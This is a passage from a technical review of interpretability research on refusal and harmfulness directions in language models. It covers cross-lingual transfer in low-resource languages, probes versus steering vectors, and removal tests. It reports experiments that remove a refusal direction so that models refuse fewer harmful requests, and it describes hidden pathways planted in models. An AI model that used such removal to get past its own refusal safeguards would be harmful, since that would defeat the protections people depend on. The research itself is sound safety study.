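The English row of the table is evidence against the model using a different concept to refuse in these languages. If refusals in Tajik depended on a separate concept, removing the English direction should leave them in place. Instead, removing it closed 89% of the headroom, which on 572 requests would be about 41 of 46 refusals. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

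The direction computed from Bashkir requests may still represent something other than refusal. Removing it made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, and the drop in compliance from 87.9% to 72.2% is too large to be sampling error. The direction might partly reflect topic differences between the harmful and harmless requests, or quirks of the machine translation, which Ivanova found hardest to check in Bashkir. Damage to the model's Bashkir could also change how the classifier labels the model's replies, so removing random directions of the same kind would show whether the drop has anything to do with refusal.

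A noisy estimate is another possible reading. Suppose that the average harmful and harmless activations lie a distance D apart, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 dimensions. A difference of means from n₁ harmful and n₂ harmless examples then has a cosine with the true direction of roughly

D / √(D² + 100 (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Wang and colleagues used 128 examples of each kind, after discarding harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse. In Tajik, the model refuses only 8% of harmful requests, so the same filter could leave very few harmful examples. With 20 harmful and 128 harmless examples, the cosine is 0.86 when the signal is strong (D = 4) but only 0.38 when it is weak (D = 1).

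Noise in the Tajik estimate would explain why transfer between English and Tajik is so lopsided, since a noisy estimate misses most of what the languages share, which an accurate English estimate can remove. Refusals in Tajik may also be easier to remove because the model was already closer to complying. Neither explains why the Tajik direction affects Belarusian and English requests more than Tajik ones.

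The estimate could also come from the wrong layer. At layer 30, the layer used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost orthogonal to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. The Bashkir direction most resembled the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so around layers 20 to 25.

Computing the direction twice, from separate halves of the data, would show how much of it is noise. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this for refusal directions in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and found a reliability of 0.99 with 400 prompts of each kind. A much lower reliability for Bashkir would support the noise explanation.

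### Does the model distinguish harmful requests in these languages?

The remaining reading is that the model barely distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each activation's average distance a to its own class with its average distance b to the other class:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average score is near 1 when the classes are compact and far apart, and about 0 when they are completely mixed. The averages were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. The classes are therefore furthest apart in the languages whose directions transferred well.

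This agreement is less convincing than it looks. In the models Wang and colleagues tested, Yoruba had a higher silhouette score than German (0.317 against 0.218 in Llama, and 0.288 against 0.241 in Qwen), although the models refused far less often in Yoruba. A probe can also be nearly perfect when the score is low. Suppose again that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 dimensions, and that the centers of the two classes are 4 apart. Two activations from the same class are typically about √200 = 14.1 apart, and two from different classes are about √(200 + 16) = 14.7 apart. The silhouette score is only 0.04 because it includes the noise in every dimension. A probe along the line between the centers would still misclassify only about 2% of the requests, because it ignores the noise in all other directions.

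In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training data and 43.9% in those with little. Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from the ten best-resourced languages and used it as a probe to score requests in the others. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, and it was high for several model-language pairs with few refusals.

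Harmful requests scored lower on average in the low-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. This is the shifted mean described in the earlier section on confounds. Adding the direction restored many of the missing refusals, although more of it had to be added in low-resource languages. On this evidence, the models represent harm in those languages but often don't refuse.

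In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) argue that such tests are too easy because ordinary harmless requests differ from harmful ones in many superficial ways. They trained probes on English and applied them to nine other languages in two tests. The easy test contrasted harmful requests from AdvBench, a safety benchmark, with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The hard test used XSTest, whose harmless requests are worded like harmful ones. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B.

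| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The pattern was similar in a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B. One superficial cue in the easy test is punctuation. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that every AdvBench request ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca instruction does, so a classifier that looks only at the last character separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99. Translation often preserves final punctuation, so unless researchers strip it first, a probe could learn "ends in a full stop" instead of the intended concept and still transfer across languages. This cue could also confound the results of Aziz and colleagues, whose requests come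 largely from the same two sources.

Poor translation can't easily explain the drop on the hard test. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured their overlap with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had similar overlap, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.019 in Vietnamese. But overall overlap may miss a single mistranslated word, which can be enough to remove the difference between a harmless request and a similar harmful one.

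Balani and Panda describe the drop as a degraded representation of harm. To establish that, they would need the scores of probes trained and tested within Telugu and within Amharic (the diagonal scores). A high score would suggest that the model represents harm along a different direction in that language, rather than in a degraded form.

A model built for several languages can represent harm similarly in all of them. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model made for English and the major Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the harm direction for English had a cosine of about 0.90 with those for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The signal was stronger in English, however, where the difference between harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages.

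A weak signal combined with a noisy estimate fits the Bashkir and Tajik results better than a separate concept of refusal does. Neither language was in the hard test or in the 23-language study. Probes trained within each language on closely matched requests would show how weak the signal is.

### "This is harmful" or "I will refuse"

Even if the direction transferred perfectly to every language, it could stand for either harm or the coming refusal. In Wang and colleagues' filtered training data, the model tends to refuse every harmful request, so the labels for harm and refusal coincide almost completely. They acknowledge that a model must recognise harm before it refuses, and they say their direction belongs to the later step. Aziz and colleagues compute their direction in much the same way but call it a harmfulness direction.

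The 23-language results contain a clue. In low-resource languages, the models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones. A score that recorded only whether the model refuses would have an AUROC of

(1 + 0.439 − 0.098) / 2 = 0.67

The actual values were mostly above 0.85, so the direction carries more information than the final decision does. Leaving aside superficial cues, the extra information could be about harm. It could also be about an inclination to refuse, which harmful requests strengthen, but often not enough to cause a refusal.

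Harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses provide a better test. Both occur even without any trick in the wording. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the mismatched requests were closer to.

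They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that separate the user's turn from the reply. The model has processed the entire request at both positions.

| Request | At the end of the request, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless requests | refused harmful requests |
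| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful requests | accepted harmless requests |

Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request, where activations group by whether the request is harmful, and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt, where they group by whether the model refuses. Studies of refusal commonly use the end of the prompt, which suggests that their directions are better described as "I will refuse" than as harmfulness.

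The clusters don't settle whether the activations at the end of the prompt group by refusal or by harm. In their online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers point out that these activations might still group by harm, with the model misjudging some requests. If the model mistook a harmless request for a harmful one, it would refuse, and the request would land in the harmful cluster. Harding's condition on misrepresentation highlights this ambiguity.

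### A question that reverses the answers

Steering with either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't tell the two apart. A model normally answers harmful requests with words of refusal and harmless ones with words of agreement. Zhao and colleagues reversed this link by appending the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and telling the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct response to a harmful request is then "Certainly", a word that usually begins a helpful reply.

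The two concepts now make opposite predictions. If a direction stands for harm, adding it should produce "Certainly". If it stands for refusal, adding it should produce "No". Zhao and colleagues tested both kinds of request:

| Request | Answer without steering | Intervention | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (baking a cake) | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless (baking a cake) | No | Add refusal direction | No |
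| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

These answers are typical, but individual requests varied. The harmless request gives weak evidence about the refusal direction, because a direction with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The harmful request gives stronger evidence, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas making the request seem more harmful should have kept it at "Certainly".

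The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse when there is no added question and answer "Certainly" when there is one. A direction that only promoted words of refusal, or only words of agreement, could not do both. The effect depends on what the question asks, as we would expect if the direction represents a concept that later layers can use in different ways.

### Objections to separate directions

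In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing to answer it, since a model that was refusing would have said so. In reply, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may be a shallow signal that directly produces words used in refusals. This adds a third candidate for what the direction represents, "the reply starts with a negative word". To separate it from "I will refuse", one could let the model answer the question freely and count how often steering leads it to decline. The researchers expect a mix of refusals and answers.

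The reader's objection doesn't affect the result for harmfulness, but it weakens the case for the label "refusal", since a direction for the word "No" would produce the same answers in the table.

A low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions also does not show that they represent two concepts. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama2, but they computed the directions from different tokens, which could make them differ even if the concept were the same. In four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer computed one harm direction from the last token and another from the maximum of each activation entry over all the tokens, and the two were about 73° apart, a cosine of roughly 0.3. Each direction still detected harm well when tested on activations taken the other way, with average AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98. The evidence for two concepts therefore comes mostly from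 the steering experiment.

Reblitz-Richardson found a similar problem at the token just before the reply. The activations there have only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in the four models tested, so unrelated directions often overlap considerably. In OLMo-3, the cosine between the directions for refusal and moral judgement was 0.10, while 5% of the comparison directions had cosines above 0.41. The low cosine is consistent with refusal and moral judgement being separate decisions, but many unrelated pairs would have a similar cosine.

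How similar the harmfulness and refusal directions are also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine between them in Llama-3.1-8B peaked around layer 12 and dropped in the late layers. Wang and colleagues found the greatest similarity between languages at layer 12 of the same model, so their cross-lingual direction may come from a depth where the two concepts are especially hard to tell apart. In Sarvam-30B, by contrast, Kompella and Mahajan found the harm direction nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10.

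Comparisons between versions of a model also support the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, encode harmful requests almost as distinctly as the chat versions do. Llorente-Saguer fitted a separate direction for each version and found that AUROCs differed by at most 0.013 within each model family, including versions with the refusal direction removed from their weights. Harm must therefore be readable without a working refusal mechanism, although the removed direction could have held a redundant copy of the same information.

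The label "harmful" may be too broad. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3 and copied part of the activations from one request to the other, using either a single harm direction or a wider set of directions related to morality. Copying the wider set changed the model's moral judgements more than copying the harm direction alone, but it changed refusals no more. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral directions. Refusal in this model seems to depend on something like "dangerous" rather than "wrong". However, the causal experiment used only 42 pairs, and a comparison in Llama suggested that refusal there does draw on broad moral content.

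Testing transfer between types of harm could also help distinguish refusal from harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary somewhat between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A direction computed from one category that works equally well on all the others is therefore more likely to represent refusal.

In low-resource languages, the model already accepts many harmful requests, including 92% of those in Tajik. One could check how well the English harmfulness and refusal directions each separate these from accepted harmless requests in the same language. A direction for harm should still rank the harmful requests higher, provided the model represents the harm in that language, whereas a direction for the final decision should score near 0.5 because the model accepted both groups.

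### Crossing grammar with content

A "refusal" direction could also have picked up concepts other than harm and refusal. A forum post from May 2026 describes an experiment that varied both the harmfulness of the topic and the grammatical register, meaning whether a text was an instruction ("Write a tutorial on how to make a candle") or a statement about candles. The author wrote 20 sets of four short texts, one for each combination, and projected all 80 onto a direction in each of nine language models.

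The results use partial η², which compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that no factor explains:

partial η² = factor variation / (factor variation + unexplained variation)

The average was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content. These values are 1.76 and 0.09 times the unexplained variation, so register accounted for roughly 20 times as much variation as content. The harmless version scored higher than the harmful one in 77% of the sets. Testing only harmful instructions against harmless statements, or the reverse, could not have shown which factor the direction was tracking.

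The crossed design also separates "harmful" from "I will refuse". A direction for harmful content should respond to a dangerous topic in both registers, while a direction for refusal should respond mainly to harmful instructions, since a plain statement gives the model nothing to refuse. A refusal direction should therefore show an interaction between topic and register. The interaction's partial η² was only 0.002, which makes "I will refuse" an unlikely description of this direction.

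The author computed this direction, however, from pairs of short phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", averaging over all the tokens and taking the first principal component of the differences. It is different from the direction that Arditi and colleagues found by comparing harmful with harmless requests. Both of their classes consist largely of instructions, so register alone would not separate them well.

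The author also tried to isolate content, again by taking the first principal component of the differences, this time within 20 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Register still dominated content (0.613 against 0.006), and the author suggested that models may not encode harm along a direction at all. The method gives little support for this. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average before it looks for variation, and the average of these differences is the shift from harmless to harmful that all the pairs share. If the author used the standard procedure, it removed the direction that a difference of means would have found. A fairer test would project the 80 texts onto that difference of means and compare harmful with harmless topics separately for instructions and statements, to see whether it tracks harm, refusal or grammar.

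## When a direction can be read but does not steer

Zhao and colleagues mainly used steering to separate harmfulness from refusal, because probes for the two concepts classify most requests the same way. But a steering vector can fail even when a probe works, and that failure can have different causes from a probe's failure.

Probe transfer depends on where the new activations lie. A probe works if the two classes still differ along its direction. Steering transfer depends on how the later layers respond when an activation moves. For a small push of strength c along v,

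change in output ≈ c (g · v)

The output could be the log-odds of "yes" against "no". The gradient g measures how fast the output changes as each number in the activation increases. The class averages don't appear in this formula, and g doesn't appear in a probe's score, so neither kind of transfer implies the other.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network that shows how a direction can be readable without steering the output. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x.

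| Hidden number | Normal value | Weight in the output | Can a probe read x from it? | Does adding to it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 | yes | no |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 | no | yes |
| h₃ | x | 1 | yes | yes |

### Why the best probe tilts away from the concept

A good probe's output must not depend on other features, and this can make the probe's direction a poor steering vector. Suppose truth shifts an activation by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), while formality, which is unrelated to truth, shifts it by +3 or −3 along (0.8, 0.6). The two directions are not orthogonal.

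| Sentence | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (3.4, 1.8) | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| True, informal | (−1.4, −1.8) | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| False, formal | (1.4, 1.8) | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| False, informal | (−3.4, −1.8) | −3.4 | −0.6 |

The truth direction misclassifies two of the four sentences because formality also affects the score. The direction (0.6, −0.8) is perpendicular to the formality direction and classifies all four correctly.

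Adding (2, 0) would make the false formal sentence true and change nothing else. Adding 1.2 times the probe direction instead gives (2.12, 0.84). The result has the right truth value, but its formality has dropped from 3 to 1.4. A real model has many overlapping features, and moving along a probe's weights can change many of them at once.

The difference of means recovers (1, 0) here because formal sentences are equally common among the true and false sentences. If 75% of the true sentences were formal and only 25% of the false ones, the difference of means would be (4.4, 1.8), which is 2 units of truth plus 3 of formality. Steering along that direction would change formality more than truth.

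Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, measured the trade-off with a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for other features, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

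The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. In all six combinations of model and concept, steering worked best with a direction closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as far as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, but Sadeghi and Becker attribute this largely to having used different texts for probing and steering.

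They also transferred directions between models, using linear maps between the models' activations. A steering vector is a displacement, so the map from model A to model B transfers it. A probe scores activations, so transferring it from A to B requires the transpose of the map from B to A. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect, a smaller share than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison is rough because AUROCs near 1 can't differ much and the maps fitted the test texts poorly.

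How much probes and steering vectors differ also depends on the model. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means steered LLaMA-2-13B far better than the logistic direction did, but in the 70B version the two directions closed almost the same share of the gap between false and true translations (58% and 55%).

Successful steering doesn't show which concept a vector represents, either. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference of means from their texts with likely and unlikely endings, and steering with it closed 70% of the same gap in the 13B model. Truth and likelihood almost coincide for the translations, so steering on them can't show which of the two a vector represents.

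### Detecting, adding and removing

Researchers can test a direction by reading it, adding it or removing it. If the labels can be read from the direction, the activations carry information about them. If adding the direction changes the behaviour, the later layers respond to it, although such a change may never occur in normal use. If removing the direction changes the behaviour more than removing comparable random directions does, the model was relying on it.

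A forum post from April 2026 describes an experiment that ran all three tests on refusal and sycophancy, with difference-of-means and logistic directions. Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and subtracting more of a direction steadily reduced the behaviour. Removal gave less consistent results:

| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic direction |
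|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Behaviour fell | Behaviour fell |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Behaviour rose by 3 points | Behaviour fell |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Behaviour fell | No clear change |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Test failed; the AUROC was also only 0.49 | Test failed at 3 of 4 saved versions of the model |

One proposed explanation is that a difference of means can consist largely of a feature that merely correlates with the label, like formality in the uneven example. Removing the difference of means then deletes that feature and leaves most of the causal direction in place. The test was to remove the main direction of variation within the classes before computing the difference of means. On Gemma-2, removing the resulting direction cut refusals by 17 points. This supports the explanation in one case, but the experiment covers only two behaviours.

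Redundant copies of the same information complicate removal tests. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives an example in which the activation stores a label y twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first number, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. The removal breaks the behaviour if later layers use the first number, but not if they use the second.

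Jiang found such copies in networks trained to track the parity of a string or the nesting depth of brackets. In one transformer, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy on brackets by close to a third, but a refitted probe was as accurate as before. Jiang therefore argues that neither a large drop nor a small one after such a removal shows whether the model depends on the information. A clearer test was to remove directions until no linear probe beat chance. This lowered the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by under 3%.

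A vector can also fail to steer because the researcher measures the wrong behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". Probes separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding the difference-of-means vector made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. That vector may still represent "this place is unknown", because recognising an invented place and declining to answer are different concepts, as harmfulness and refusal are.

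For output format, Galeone and colleagues found one direction that both detected whether the model would wrap its output in code-block markers and, when added, removed the markers from every answer. But they had built it from the output weights for the very tokens they were counting, so a strong effect is unsurprising. They also found that the cosine between separately built detection and control directions doesn't predict which behaviours researchers can steer.

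### Reliability across inputs and prompts

An average steering effect can hide opposite effects on individual inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The researchers added each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how strongly the model preferred the option that showed the target behaviour. The slope of this preference against strength is the vector's steerability. For several datasets, the slope was negative on almost half of the inputs, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the target behaviour on those inputs.

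Some of this variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced their data so that the target answer was equally often "A" and "B", or "Yes" and "No", yet many vectors still worked much better for one label than for the other. Balancing makes the label cancel out of the average difference, but the model's response to the vector can still depend on the label.

To test transfer, they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They measured

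relative steerability = slope for the transferred vector / slope for a vector built with the new prompt

The denominator plays the same role as a probe's diagonal score. Steerability under the original and new prompts had a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. So the vectors often kept their order, but on average they were weaker under the new prompts, a change that rank correlation doesn't measure. Transfer also tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. This is a practical problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

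Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that steering worked better when the activation differences between paired positive and negative training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were further apart along the steering vector. Braun's 2026 thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which covers 36 datasets, reports the same two predictors. Readability and steerability are therefore related across behaviours, even though the best probe for one behaviour is usually not its best steering vector.

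Braun and colleagues also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but none clearly worked better than the others. A low cosine similarity between steering vectors from two prompt types is therefore weak evidence that the model uses two concepts.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts individual steering failures by type. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures, the prompt's activation had a negative projection on the steering direction. In the paper's interpretation, the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. But the model could also encode it with the opposite sign, as early layers do for the truth of negated sentences. A probe trained on similar prompts would distinguish these two explanations. Another 10–27% of failures occurred where small changes to the activations had large,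 erratic effects.

### Strength, range and limits

A vector that fails at one strength may work at another. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested personality traits at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, expression of a trait typically rose and then fell, while the answers became less coherent throughout. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) warns that steering may do nothing if it is too weak and can damage performance if it is too strong.

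Pushing with the same strength can have very different effects in two models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. Even after scaling the push to the activation's length, they had to push Gemma a tenth as hard to get a similar side effect. A fair transfer test should therefore compare effects across a range of push strengths, or at strengths that produce similar side effects.

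Strong steering can fail because it moves activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats activations as lying near a curved surface and assumes that the model decodes them less reliably the further steering pushes them from that surface. We can learn little about the concept from such a failure, because a random push of the same size might do similar damage.

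Steering can also appear to fail because the behaviour is already near its limit. For example, the model accepts 92% of Tajik requests without any intervention. Measuring the effect in log-odds helps, because the same change of 0.70 raises a probability from 98% to 99% or from 50% to 67%. Counting answers alone would show effects of 1 and 17 percentage points. Log-odds can't help if steering no longer changes the output at all.

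### Effects through an unused pathway

Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues showed this for subspace patching, which replaces an activation's component along one direction with the component from another input. In their toy network, an input of 1 gives the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the value from an input of 5 changes the hidden numbers to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

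The network behaves as if its input had changed, although h₃, the number that normally carries the input, is still 1. The patch reads the difference between the two inputs from h₁, which can't affect the output, and adds it to h₂, which is normally 0 but can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which can work out that if Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the recipient is Mary. They trained a direction in one MLP to make the model behave as if the names came in the other order. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but only 13.5% after they dropped the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the preference. A direction trained on the running sum of the layers' outputs kept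 most of its effect in the same test, going from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that concepts are often spread over many units, some of which vary with the input without affecting the next step of the computation. They also interpret the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues think that measuring how far the patch shifts the model's preference between names is more informative than counting changed answers, because several components may each contribute part of the signal.

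Wu and colleagues add that the test for an illusion would also reject h₃, the direction that really carries the input. After they drop the part of h₃ that can't affect the output, the same patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20% of the full change. This is a fair objection to the toy example, because the supposedly illusory direction produces 40% of the full change by the same calculation. If we rescale the remaining parts to length 1, both directions produce the full change. Either way, the test doesn't single out the misleading direction in a network with only one output.

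Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided the problem of definition by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. When Liu and Chen trained directions to change the pronoun a model predicted, 81–100% of the successes came mainly through the planted pathways, as long as these pushed individual units outside their normal range.

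Measuring how unusual the altered activation was did not reliably reveal these cases. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance (AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46). A test that restricted later units to their normal ranges and checked whether the effect remained did much better (AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00), but it was much less reliable when the pathway used unusual combinations of individually normal values.

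In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later units leaving their normal range. About 30% did in one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen had prevented the trained direction from using the activations' main directions of variation. The problem seems rare in ordinary use but is a serious risk when researchers optimise a direction for its effect on the output.

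### Combining the two results

The table assumes that researchers have tried several strengths and compared each transferred direction with one built from the new data.

| | Steering works in the new context | Steering fails in the new context |
|---|---|---|
| Probe works in the new context | The contexts probably share a direction that affects the output. Rivals that fit both contexts remain possible, and a removal test can help show whether the model normally relies on the direction. | The direction still carries information about the labels. It may tilt away from the concept, the behaviour may be at its limit, or it may depend on something else. This is weak evidence for a different concept. |
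| Probe fails in the new context | Later layers respond to the direction, but other features may hide the concept from the probe, or the push may use a normally silent pathway. A probe trained on the new data and a removal test can help distinguish these. | A different direction or concept is likely if a probe and a steering vector built from the new data both work there. If they fail too, the signal may be weak or the behaviour hard to steer. |
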